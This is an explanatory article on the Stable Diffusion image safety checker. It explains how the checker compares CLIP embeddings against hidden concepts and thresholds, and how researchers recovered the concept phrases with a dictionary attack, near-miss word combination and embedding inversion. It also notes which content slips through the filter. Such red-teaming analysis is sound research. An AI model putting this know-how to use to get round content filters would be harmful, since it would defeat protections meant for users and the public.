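# The Stable Diffusion Safety Checker: How Its Hidden Concepts Were Recovered and What They Revealed

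## What is the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and why did it have to be reverse-engineered?

The Stable Diffusion safety checker is a software module that accompanied the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The checker tests each finished image and replaces it with a black rectangle if it scores as sexual. Stability AI released the model in August 2022, working with the Machine Vision & Learning group at LMU Munich (CompVis) and with Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and maintains Diffusers, an open-source library for running image generators. Anyone could download the checker and read its code, but the developers published the list of things it blocked only as rows of numbers, without the words behind them. A few weeks later, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered most of those words in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion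 Safety Filter*.

### How an image reaches the checker

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and trained a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise the network predicts at each step, for 50 steps by default. The prompt guides every step because a text encoder turns its words into vectors, which the network takes in along with the half-finished picture.

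All this happens on a compressed version of the image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, images shrink eightfold in each direction, so a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell. A decoder then expands the grid into a full-size image.

In the official script, the checker runs only after the decoding step and before the program saves the file, as Esser's *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'* shows. It doesn't examine the prompt, so a harmless prompt that happens to yield a sexual picture can result in a black rectangle, and a crude prompt that yields a harmless picture can pass. OpenAI's rival generator DALL·E, by contrast, also filtered the text of prompts, as Rando and colleagues note. The checker doesn't change the generator either, which can still draw whatever it learned to draw.

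### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

The checker uses CLIP to compare an image with a concept such as nudity. OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings all have the same length, so an image and a sentence can be represented as points in the same space.

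During training, the encoders receive a batch of N matching image-text pairs, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, giving an N-by-N table of values. Training raises the N values for matching pairs and lowers all the others. The encoders thus learn to place a photograph of a cat close to the words "a photo of a cat" (the example in the survey *Generative Models* (2026)) without a hand-written rule about cats.

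Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

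Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the cat photograph's was (2, 1, 2), that of the text "a photo of a cat" was (1, 2, 2), and that of the text "a plate of spaghetti" was (2, −2, −1). Each vector has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. For the photograph and its caption, the products of the matching numbers are 2, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. For the photograph and the spaghetti text, the products are 4, −2 and −2, which sum to 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in one of the vectors would not change either result, because similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

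The checker's embeddings have 768 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The developers chose 17 short texts, the unsafe concepts, and computed their embeddings in advance. The checker runs CLIP's image encoder on the finished picture and blocks the picture if its embedding's similarity to any of the 17 exceeds that concept's threshold. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, far below the 0.89 in the toy example. Three more embeddings, for concepts labeled "special care" in the code, make the test stricter when a picture is similar enough to one of them.

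Stable Diffusion uses CLIP in two ways. CLIP's text encoder supplies the vectors that steer the image generator, and its image encoder helps to check the finished picture.

### The release of August 2022

On 10 August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened the model to researchers, who had to request the weights, the learned numbers the code needs to produce anything useful. The code update for this stage, *stable diffusion* (Rombach, 2022), limited the weights to research and forbade recipients to pass them on. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who had led the work, wrote the accompanying model card, which described the model's purpose, training and limits. They warned that the training data came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that "contains adult material", and that the model was not fit for products without additional safety mechanisms.

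The version of Stable Diffusion first given to researchers had no safety checker. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access, and that the model lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures or content that OpenAI deemed too toxic. By then Stability AI was also running a test with more than 10,000 users, who made 1.7 million images a day.

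Rando and colleagues say the checker was added to the code only three days before the public release. This fits the file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), where the checker's weights appeared on 20 August. Stability AI made the model public on 22 August, twelve days after the research announcement, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Users with a good consumer graphics card could now run it at home. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the blogger Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing".

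Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* briefly introduced the checker as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default", noted that users could readily adjust its parameters, and invited suggestions for improving it. In the notes to the public code, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, Esser (2022) wrote that the checker was meant to reduce "the probability of explicit outputs", but still advised against using the weights in services or products without additional safety mechanisms.

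### What was open and what was hidden

The developers had disclosed a great deal by the standards of commercial image generators in 2022. The checker's code was in Diffusers, where anyone could follow the test line by line. Its weights were in a public file of about 1.2 gigabytes, which included the image encoder, the 17 unsafe concepts, the 3 special-care concepts and the threshold for each. Hugging Face's *safety checker* code only reserves space for the concepts by setting every value to 1, and the weights file supplies the real values. The concepts are 20 vectors of 768 numbers each, 15,360 in all, and together with the 20 thresholds they determine what the checker blocks.

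The release did not include the 20 short texts from which the developers had computed the vectors. CLIP's text encoder computes a vector from a phrase, but CLIP has no component that computes the phrase from the vector. Rando and colleagues compare the stored vectors to hashes, the scrambled values that a website keeps in place of its users' passwords. The website can check a password by scrambling it and comparing the result with the stored value. In the same way, the checker can test a picture against "concept number 5" even if the computer's owner doesn't know what that concept is.

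There was very little documentation to fill the gap. When Rando and colleagues examined the checker in September 2022, it had no model card, and they had to search through unmerged code changes to find out which version of CLIP it used. According to the history of the checker's Hugging Face page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), a model card was added only on 25 November 2022, after the paper had appeared. Replicate, a company that runs models for paying users, has a copy of the card on its own *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* page. In that copy, the entries for developer, licence, training data, test data and results all read "More information needed". Most of the rest is about CLIP in general, and none of it lists the concepts.

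The developers' brief descriptions also differed. Stability AI wrote of outputs that users might not desire, Esser of explicit outputs, and Hugging Face's *Releases*, the version notes for Diffusers, of "unsafe content". *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's later addition to the model's documentation, mentioned "NSFW concepts" (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"). These phrases cover different images. A picture of a bloody killing, for example, is unsafe on most readings but explicit on only some. Children were among the model's early users, but someone building an application for them could not have learned from any of these texts whether the checker would stop such a picture.

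One user opened a public query in the Diffusers project titled "What are the original NSFW concepts used in the safety checker?" Another replied to natolambert's addition, which described the concepts as "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. This user wanted at least broad hints of what the checker detected besides nudity, since some people would want to be sure it blocked certain things and others would want to know if it blocked too much. The checker turned out to detect only nudity and sex, but no one could have known that from the documentation. The remaining option was to reverse-engineer the checker, which means working out how it functioned by examining the checker itself.

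### The 2022 paper and its terms

Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich reverse-engineered the safety checker with Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wanted to know how it works, what it checks for and what it misses. The title of their paper refers to red-teaming, a computer security practice in which testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses.

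The published code answered most of the first question. To answer the second, the researchers had to recover the hidden texts, and they found that all 17 unsafe concepts concerned nudity or sex. To answer the third, they generated images of various subjects and checked which ones passed the filter. Violent and gory images passed freely, and so did some sexual ones.

Some of these answers are better supported than others. Anyone with the files can read the code, recover the concepts, and get the same result. The search for failures was more informal. Rando and colleagues call it illustrative and don't claim to have covered every offensive or dangerous subject. They counted blocked images for a handful of prompts, which is enough to prove that the checker fails in certain ways but not to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

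A false positive is a harmless image that the checker blocks, and a false negative is an image that should be blocked but passes. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) seems to describe a false positive: she entered a prompt about dolphins to illustrate a blog post and got a black square. She could only guess at the reason because the square had replaced the image she needed to inspect.

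The meaning of "should" in that definition depends on what the checker is meant to do. Rando and colleagues count gory scenes that get through as false negatives, which is correct if the goal is to stop disturbing pictures in general. If the goal is only to detect the 17 concepts, those scenes are outside the checker's task, and the fault is in the choice of concepts. While the concepts were secret, an outsider who saw gore pass could not tell whether the checker was bad at detecting gore or had never been set up to detect it.

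White-box access to a classifier means knowing its code and weights, which makes it possible to compute how each pixel of an image affects the output. Someone with black-box access can only submit images and observe the results. Everyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion had white-box access to its checker from the first day. Keeping the concepts secret did not reduce that access, because the checker computes only with the concepts' vectors, not the words they represent.

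## How does the checker decide that an image is unsafe?

The program that tests a picture against the 17 unsafe concepts and their thresholds is short. An early copy on Hugging Face has 84 lines, including blank lines and imports. The program also checks for the three special-care concepts, all of which describe children. If a picture resembles one of these, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds slightly.

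### From the finished picture to 768 numbers

Stable Diffusion's decoder produces pixel values from roughly −1 to 1. The official script, as Esser merged it, rescales these values to the range from 0 to 1, clips any that fall outside it, and converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 255, the usual format of an image file. A preprocessing routine then makes a second copy of the picture. With CLIP's standard settings, it shrinks this copy to 224 by 224 pixels and shifts the red, green and blue values to the range typical of CLIP's training images. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, the copy has only about a fifth as many pixels as the original. The checker bases its decision on the small copy and, if it classifies the image as unsafe, blacks out the full-size one.

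The small copy goes into the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's CLIP models. ViT stands for vision transformer, L for large, and 14 for the width in pixels of the square patches into which the encoder divides the picture. The encoder turns each of the 256 patches (16 rows of 16) into a vector and passes the vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, the patches exchange information. An extra vector, which belongs to no patch, collects a summary of the whole picture. A final matrix multiplication (the "visual projection" in the code) converts this summary from 1,024 numbers to 768, the length of the model's text embeddings.

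The rest of the program uses only these 768 numbers. They describe the picture as a whole, so the checker cannot judge one corner of it separately.

### Twenty comparisons

The program divides the image embedding and the 20 stored vectors by their lengths, so that every vector has length 1. The cosine similarity of two vectors is then their dot product, and one matrix multiplication computes all the similarities for a set of concepts. Two names in the code can be misleading. The function that computes the similarities is called `cosine_distance`, although its result increases as two vectors get closer. The thresholds are called "weights", although the program subtracts them and never multiplies by them.

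Write e for the image embedding, k₁ to k₃ for the special-care concepts and u₁ to u₃ for their thresholds. The program first computes

cos(e, kⱼ) − uⱼ, rounded to three decimals,

for each of the three. If any result is above 0, the adjustment a becomes 0.01. Otherwise it stays at 0. The program then turns to the unsafe concepts c₁ to c₁₇, with thresholds t₁ to t₁₇, and computes a score for each:

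sᵢ = cos(e, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a, rounded to three decimals.

It blocks the image if at least one of the 17 scores is above 0.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19. Its score is −0.005, so it passes this test. If the same image also matches a special-care concept, the program adds 0.01, which raises the score to +0.005, and the checker blocks the image. The table shows a few other borderline cases for the same threshold.

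| Similarity to the unsafe concept | Special-care match | Score | Outcome of this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | no | −0.005 | passes |
| 0.185 | yes | +0.005 | black image |
| 0.175 | yes | −0.005 | passes |
| 0.1903 | no | 0.000 | passes |
| 0.1907 | no | +0.001 | black image |

The last two rows show the effect of rounding. An image that exceeds the threshold by less than about 0.0005 passes, because its score rounds to 0 and the checker flags only scores above 0.

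The checker compares each of the 17 scores with its own threshold rather than adding them together. It blacks out an image that barely exceeds one threshold, even if the image is far from the other 16 concepts, but passes an image that falls just short of all 17. One badly chosen concept is therefore enough to cause false positives if its phrase happens to lie near harmless pictures.

The program blocks an image by setting every pixel to zero, which turns it black. It also logs a warning that it may have detected NSFW content and suggests another prompt or another seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). The program records a score for every concept but returns only the image and a yes or no, so it discarded the score that would have explained Boykis' black square. Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that runs the checker on any picture and displays the matched concepts.

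### The special-care adjustment

A special-care match does not block an image on its own. An ordinary picture of a child at a birthday party may well match one of the three special-care concepts, but it still passes unless one of its 17 unsafe scores is above 0 after the adjustment. Rando and colleagues found this two-stage approach sensible but the implementation "quite simplistic".

The adjustment is simplistic because it has only two values, 0 and 0.01. An image that strongly matches all three special-care concepts gets the same 0.01 as an image that barely matches one, and an image just below all three thresholds gets 0. The program resets the adjustment for each image, so a child in one picture does not affect the test for others in the same batch.

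A programmer who tries to make the filter stricter can accidentally give pictures that resemble children a weaker test than all other pictures. The adjustment starts at 0, and according to a comment beside it in the code, a higher starting value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. However, a special-care match sets the adjustment to 0.01, whatever its starting value. If the starting value were 0.03, for example, the match would lower the adjustment to 0.01. This can't happen with the default of 0.

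Other versions of the program handle the adjustment slightly differently. A later copy of the file on Hugging Face contains a second routine for ONNX, a format for moving models between software packages, where the starting value affects only the three special-care comparisons. Raising it therefore never directly strengthens the 17 tests that block images. Bumblebee, a library that runs neural networks in the programming language Elixir, has no adjustable starting value. Neither version rounds the scores, so both would block the image with a similarity of 0.1903 in the table above. Rounding changes the scores only slightly, but it can make two programs with the same weights give different results for the same image. In all versions, a special-care match raises the scores.

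The 2022 paper describes this adjustment inconsistently. In the main text, Rando and colleagues correctly write that a special-care match lowers the thresholds for the 17 unsafe concepts. But in the pseudocode in Appendix C, an informal outline of the program's steps, they swap the two values, setting the adjustment to 0 after a special-care match and 0.01 otherwise. Adding this adjustment to the score, as the real program does, would give pictures that resemble children the more lenient test. Subtracting it would give those pictures the stricter test, as intended, but every image would then face thresholds 0.01 higher than in the real program.

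The pseudocode also sets the adjustment again for each special-care concept, so the last of the three comparisons overrides the first two. In the real program, a match with the first concept counts even if the other two don't match.

This looks like a mistake in the appendix rather than a change in the software, because the code that Boykis reproduced in November 2022 has the same rule as the early and later copies on Hugging Face. The error matters to anyone who rebuilds the checker from the paper alone, but it doesn't affect the recovery of the hidden concepts, which depends only on the stored vectors.

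### The geometry of the test

The program divides every embedding by its length, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, in a space of 768 dimensions. The condition cos(e, c) > t then becomes e · c > t. The points where e · c equals t form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane, which is perpendicular to c and at a distance t from the origin. Each test's hyperplane cuts a cap off the sphere, and the checker blocks an image if its embedding falls in any of the 17 caps.

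A threshold can also be written as an angle. A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to about 79 degrees, so a concept with this threshold has a cap containing every direction within 79 degrees of its own. The lowest threshold, 0.18, corresponds to 79.6 degrees and the highest, 0.22, to 77.3. If the concept were at the North Pole of a globe, the 79-degree cap would reach down to 11 degrees north of the equator. The special-care adjustment effectively lowers each threshold by 0.01, which moves the edge of each of the 17 caps about 0.6 degrees further from its concept.

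The cap covers a far smaller share of the surface in 768 dimensions than on a globe, where a cap with an edge at 79 degrees covers about 40 percent. With that many dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies very close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. The similarity between a fixed vector and a random direction averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A threshold of 0.19 is more than five standard deviations above that average, so the cap covers less than one ten-millionth of the surface. An angle as small as 79 degrees is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, even though two arrows that far apart on a sheet of paper would seem unrelated.

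This calculation assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, but CLIP's image embeddings cluster in one small part of it and its text embeddings in another. Whether 0.19 is high or low depends on how far apart those two parts are.

### Why thresholds near 0.2 are not low

Even an image and an accurate caption of it have a low cosine similarity in CLIP. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured an average image-text score of 30.48 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that people captioned in full sentences. The score is the cosine multiplied by a constant. If the constant is CLIP's usual 100, the average cosine is about 0.30, an angle of 72 degrees. A single word such as "nude" leaves out most of what is in a picture, and Rando and colleagues note that the embedding of a detailed image lies quite far from that of one such word. A threshold for single words and short phrases therefore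 has to be lower than the typical score of a full caption.

The low scores come from CLIP's modality gap (a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text). *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the embedding space, each a narrow cone.

A small example shows how this keeps the similarities low. Suppose each embedding had three numbers, with the first large for every image, the second large for every text, and only the third dependent on the subject. A photograph of a cat might be (2, 0, 1) and the text "a photo of a cat" (0, 2, 1). Their third numbers match, but their dot product is only 1. Each has length √5, so the cosine similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. A text on the opposite subject, (0, 2, −1), would get −0.2. Neither value is close to 1, and only the difference between them reflects the subject.

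Real CLIP embeddings contain something like these marker numbers. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. They found nine positions in the vector that indicate the kind of input. Two of these were enough to tell images from texts without error on the COCO images and captions they used. For ViT-L/14, the model size the checker uses, *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding on COCO. That is large for embeddings scaled to length 1, since two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

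*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a sense of how similar unrelated pairs are. On COCO, the average similarity was about 0.3 between two images or between two texts, but close to 0 between an image and a text. These averages are consistent with the distance of 0.82 between the image and text centers, even if the two sources didn't use exactly the same model. The squared distance equals the average similarity among images, plus the average among texts, minus twice the average between images and texts, which puts that last average at about −0.04. If unrelated image-text pairs average about 0 and good captions about 0.3, a threshold of 0.19 is well toward the upper end of that range.

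Other studies report different typical similarities. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) tested ViT-B/32 on CIFAR100, a set of very small photographs in 100 categories. The average similarity was 0.20 across all pairs of images and class descriptions, and only 0.26 for the correct pairs. A threshold of 0.19 would be useless with that model and those pictures, because the average pair would exceed it. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) found matched pairs 61 to 68 degrees apart, or cosines of 0.37 to 0.48, in the CLIP models it compared, which are probably not OpenAI's own. A different training method reduced the angle to about 51 degrees, or a cosine of 0.63.

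A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the model it was chosen for. If a developer replaced the checker's encoder with a newer or better CLIP model but kept the old thresholds, the filter could block nearly everything or nearly nothing. None of these measurements used the checker's 17 concepts, so they give a sense of scale for a threshold of 0.19 but can't show whether 0.20 would have been better.

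Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the encoders' random starting weights. Even before training, each encoder's outputs fall within a narrow cone, the two cones differ, and training doesn't bring them together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that this can't be the full explanation, because a gap remained after training in an idealized case without separate starting cones or wrongly paired data. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to all others.

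The formula for that training shows, at least, why nothing forces the similarities of matching pairs up to 1. For each image, CLIP's training program computes

exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ),

where s is the similarity to the image's own caption, the sum runs over the similarities sₖ to all captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling constant. Training pushes this fraction toward 1. If one adds 0.1 to every similarity, the top and the bottom grow by the same factor and the fraction stays the same. CLIP learns to rank the right caption above the wrong ones, and the absolute level of the similarities has no influence on its success.

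CLIP's usual applications depend only on the ranking of similarities. To classify a picture, a program compares it with several texts and picks the best match, so shifting all the similarities by the same amount doesn't change the result. *Mind the Gap* even reports that widening the gap sometimes improved accuracy, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the size of the gap did not follow the same pattern as accuracy when the encoders grew. The safety checker instead compares the image's similarity to a concept such as "nude" with a fixed number, without checking whether a harmless alternative such as "a dolphin" fits better. Its decision therefore depends on the absolute level of similarity, which CLIP's training does not determine.

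The special-care adjustment of 0.01 moves each cutoff by little more than half a degree, but it can change the verdict on a fair number of borderline pictures because similarity scores are often so close. In the CIFAR100 test, *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* also found that the correct description beat the best wrong one by a median of 0.005, half the size of the adjustment. The adjustment makes no difference to a picture that scores 0.15.

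### Thresholds set by hand

The developers trained nothing for this task. OpenAI had trained both of CLIP's encoders for general use, and the code marks the 20 concept vectors as fixed so that training would not change them. At four bytes per number, the vectors and thresholds take up about 60 kilobytes, or roughly 0.005 percent of CompVis's weights file. Nearly all the rest of the file is the image encoder.

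The safety checker has the same mathematical form as a linear classifier trained on CLIP embeddings. Such a classifier computes the dot product of an image's embedding with a vector w and blocks the image if the result exceeds a number b. Training would choose w and b to make as few errors as possible on thousands of labeled pictures. In the safety checker, w is the embedding of a phrase, and a person picked b. The developers therefore did not have to collect and label pornography, and they can add a concept by writing a phrase and choosing a threshold. The drawback is that w points wherever CLIP places the phrase, which may not be the direction that best separates explicit pictures from harmless ones.

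A comment in Bumblebee's code describes the thresholds as "hand-engineered", and its documentation refers to the safety section of the Stable Diffusion model card. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, likewise called the tuning very manual and dependent on human judgment. Neither explains how the developers set the thresholds. The developers may have adjusted each one until the results on sample pictures seemed right, but they published no test set, error rates or reason for any particular value.

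Rando and colleagues published the thresholds to two decimal places. Of the 17 unsafe concepts, nine have a threshold of 0.19, five have 0.21, and the other three have 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The special-care thresholds are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22.

It makes sense to give each concept its own threshold because some phrases score higher than others against every kind of picture, including harmless ones. A phrase's average similarity to a large set of pictures equals the dot product of its vector with the average picture embedding, and phrases with a higher average need a higher threshold to compensate. The spread of thresholds from 0.18 to 0.22 may reflect these differences. It may also reflect how strict the developers wanted to be about each concept, since a lower threshold catches more of what a phrase describes but also blocks more unrelated pictures.

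## How were the hidden concepts recovered?

Rando and colleagues recovered the concepts by guessing. They ran thousands of words through the CLIP text encoder that the developers had used and compared each result with the 20 stored vectors. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, in which an attacker who can't unscramble a hidden value scrambles many likely originals and looks for a match. One pass through the word lists took about a minute. With some additional guesswork, they recovered the exact wording of 17 concepts and came close on the other three. A file found later contained the exact wording of those three.

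### A precedent from password cracking

The paper cites *Password Security*, in which Morris and Thompson (1979) described how they had protected logins on Unix, the operating system developed at Bell Labs. Unix at first stored its users' passwords unencrypted in a file, so anyone who got a copy could read them all. The designers replaced each password with an encrypted form, much like the hashes that websites store today. More than five years of attempts to reverse the encryption had achieved little.

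An attacker could encrypt guesses and compare them with the stored passwords instead of reversing the encryption. Encrypting and checking one guess took about 1.25 milliseconds on a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, so an attacker could try all 250,000 words of a large dictionary in about five minutes. Morris and Thompson tested their methods on 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely, and the dictionary search alone found about a third of them. They also noted that checking an encrypted guess against a whole file of passwords took hardly any longer than checking it against one. The same is true of the safety checker, because comparing an encoded word with all 20 vectors takes very little computing.

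The size of the stored value offers little protection, as one of their anecdotes shows. A computer center gave its users random passwords of eight letters and digits. Trying every such string would have taken 112 years, but the program that produced the passwords could generate only a small number of them, and an attacker tried them all in about a minute. The checker's vectors have a similar weakness. A list of 768 numbers can take an astronomical number of values, but the developers made theirs only from short English phrases for things they wanted to block. Rando and colleagues therefore argue that even a true cryptographic hash would not have kept the concepts secret.

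Unix's designers responded with slower encryption, longer passwords and a "salt", a random number added to each password before encryption. The salt gave every password 4,096 possible encrypted forms, so testing a guess against a large collection took 4,096 times as much work. Salting would not work for the safety checker, because pictures of a concept would no longer score high against its stored vector if that vector were moved from where CLIP places the concept. Longer and stranger phrases would have been harder to guess, but they would probably have described what the developers wanted to block less well.

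### Finding the encoder and the words

The attack works only with the encoder that produced the hidden embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encoded the same texts with different models and found an average cosine similarity close to 0 for most pairs of models. A correct guess encoded with the wrong model would therefore appear wrong. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) compared published methods for recovering text from embeddings and found that every one needed either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

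Rando and colleagues found the name of the checker's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, in unmerged changes to the Diffusers code, and anyone could download that model. The developers could hardly have kept the name secret for long, because the checker needs the matching image encoder to run. The encoder's weights were therefore in the same public file as the hidden concepts, and an outsider could have compared those weights with the CLIP models that OpenAI had released.

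The researchers guessed that the concepts were short English phrases and began with single words. They combined the 10,000 most common English words with two public lists of obscene words, a list of body parts, and the names of all Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. Forum names include slang and abbreviations that a list of common words may lack. Encoding the combined list and computing the similarities took around a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card that most cloud companies rented for less than a dollar.

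A match meant a cosine similarity of 1. The encoder always produces the same vector for the same text, so the right phrase reproduces the stored vector's direction exactly, apart from tiny rounding errors. Two different phrases are very unlikely to agree across all 768 numbers. Anyone with the files can repeat the check for any concept. The exact matches also show that the developers encoded the bare words, without added words such as "a photo of", which would have changed the vectors.

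### Why a near miss helps

With a good cryptographic hash, changing one letter of a password produces an unrelated value, so an attacker who is one letter off learns only that the guess was wrong. CLIP's training, by contrast, places texts with similar meanings close together, so a wrong guess with a high similarity points toward the answer.

Rando and colleagues found phrases that were not in their lists. When no word matched a concept exactly, they recorded the ten words with the highest similarity. For "explicit content", both "explicit" and "content" scored high, so they combined the two. They found at least one other two-word phrase the same way.

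A simplified calculation shows how far such words can stand out. Suppose that any two unrelated words have a similarity of 0.3, about the average between two COCO captions, and that the vector for a two-word phrase points exactly midway between the vectors for its words. Each of the two words then has a similarity to the phrase of

√((1 + 0.3) / 2) ≈ 0.81,

while the similarity of any unrelated word is

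(0.3 + 0.3) / √(2 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37.

CLIP does not simply average words, and real scores are less tidy, but a much smaller gap would still bring both words to the top of the list.

The 10,000 common words can form about 100 million ordered pairs, and trying them all at the speed of the original search would take one graphics card about a week. The ten most promising words form only 90 ordered pairs, which a person can read through. The shortcut fails if one of the two words doesn't make the top ten, perhaps because synonyms of the other word fill the list.

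### What the search found

Rando and colleagues matched 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two unsafe concepts had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95, and their guess for the remaining special-care concept had a similarity of 0.94. These scores measure similarity between two texts, so they are not on the same scale as the checker's thresholds, which apply to similarity between an image and a text.

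The table groups the concepts by type, with the later corrections included.

| Type of concept | Number | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| General labels for sexual or adult material, such as "nsfw" | 7 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Sexual body parts | 6 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Single words for nakedness | 2 | 0.19 |
| A swear word | 1 | 0.19 |
| Nudity of a child | 1 | 0.22 |
| Special care: descriptions of children | 3 | 0.19–0.22 |

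Several of the labels, including "uncensored" and "18+", don't name anything visible in a picture. People attach them to pictures on the web, so what such a concept matches depends on which pictures those words accompanied in CLIP's training data. These labels are much harder to interpret than the name of a body part.

The three inexact guesses had almost the same scores, but some errors were more serious than others. Two of them don't change our understanding of what the checker looks for. For the special-care concept, the researchers guessed "small" where the developers had written "little". For the unsafe concept with the score of 0.95, they guessed a body part that was already on the list, and the real phrase was the same word with "visible" in front of it.

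The guess "naked person" had a similarity of 0.93 to the real phrase, which was about a child. The developers had given child nudity its own blocking concept, but someone relying on the guess would have concluded that the 17 blocking concepts dealt with nudity and sex in general, and that children mattered only through the special-care adjustment. A regulator, or a company deciding whether it needed a second filter, would want to know about this concept, and the score of 0.93 didn't show that the guess had missed it. The two phrases are close in CLIP's space because they describe similar pictures, although those pictures differ greatly in law and in nearly everyone's moral judgment.

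The concept also has the highest threshold of the 17, at 0.22. The developers may have set it high to compensate for a phrase that scores high against all pictures, so the threshold isn't necessarily lenient. A special-care match lowers the threshold to 0.21, and any of the other 16 concepts can still block the picture.

All three missing phrases consist of an ordinary adjective and an ordinary noun, so the week-long search through pairs of words would very probably have found them. The researchers stopped at close guesses, which were enough to show that the list was about sex and nudity.

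### The list in LAION's repository

After the paper appeared, someone told Rando and colleagues that the list was already online in plain words. It was in a settings file for a detector of sexual images, in a code repository of LAION, the organization that had assembled the LAION-5B image collection. Nothing there explained how the concepts were used or that Stable Diffusion's checker relied on them. The checker's developers had not linked to the repository, and they did not mention it when a Diffusers user asked what the hidden concepts were.

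abhishek-kumar, a Hugging Face user, later posted what appears to be a copy of the repository under the name *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*. The settings file in this copy is only 482 bytes long, so the whole list fits in fewer than 500 characters. Next to it are two files of numbers for detecting violence, one of them for the CLIP model that the checker uses.

The LAION file confirmed the 17 exact matches, but a similarity of 1 had already settled their wording. The file was more useful for the three missing phrases, which Rando and colleagues added to a revised version of the paper. That is how the mistake about "naked person" came to light. Anyone can verify these phrases without relying on LAION by encoding them and checking that their similarity to the stored vectors is 1.

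One difference is that LAION's file lists five special concepts, while the checker has only three. The developers may have dropped two before the release, or LAION may have written the file for a slightly different filter. Rando and colleagues could not find out which, and attributed such unanswered questions to the field being new and fragmented. The two extra concepts have no effect on the checker, but someone who had found only the LAION file would have described the checker wrongly.

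### Recovery without a word list

The dictionary attack succeeded because the phrases were short and easy to guess. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) notes that trying every possibility is impractical for longer texts. Its method, vec2text, trains one language model to propose a text for a given embedding. The program encodes the proposal, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to write a better version. After repeated corrections, the best setup exactly recovered 92 percent of texts that were 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This kind of attack is called embedding inversion.

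The test most relevant to the checker used the checker's own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model on about three million image captions to reconstruct a text from its CLIP embedding, then tested it on simple phrases about animals and people. With this encoder, the model reproduced 81.8 percent of phrases such as "an orange cat" word for word, but only 33.0 percent of phrases such as "a cat". It tended to add details to the bare nouns, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". It did worse on longer descriptions, and its average over all types, excluding numbers and negations, was 28.5 percent.

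The three phrases that the dictionary attack missed each pair an adjective with a noun, the easiest form for this method, so it might well have recovered them without a word list. This is only a guess, because the training captions came from a cleaned collection that probably contained few explicit words, and a model rarely generates words that were rare in its training data. The single words on the checker's list might have been harder for this method than for the dictionary attack, which found them in a minute.

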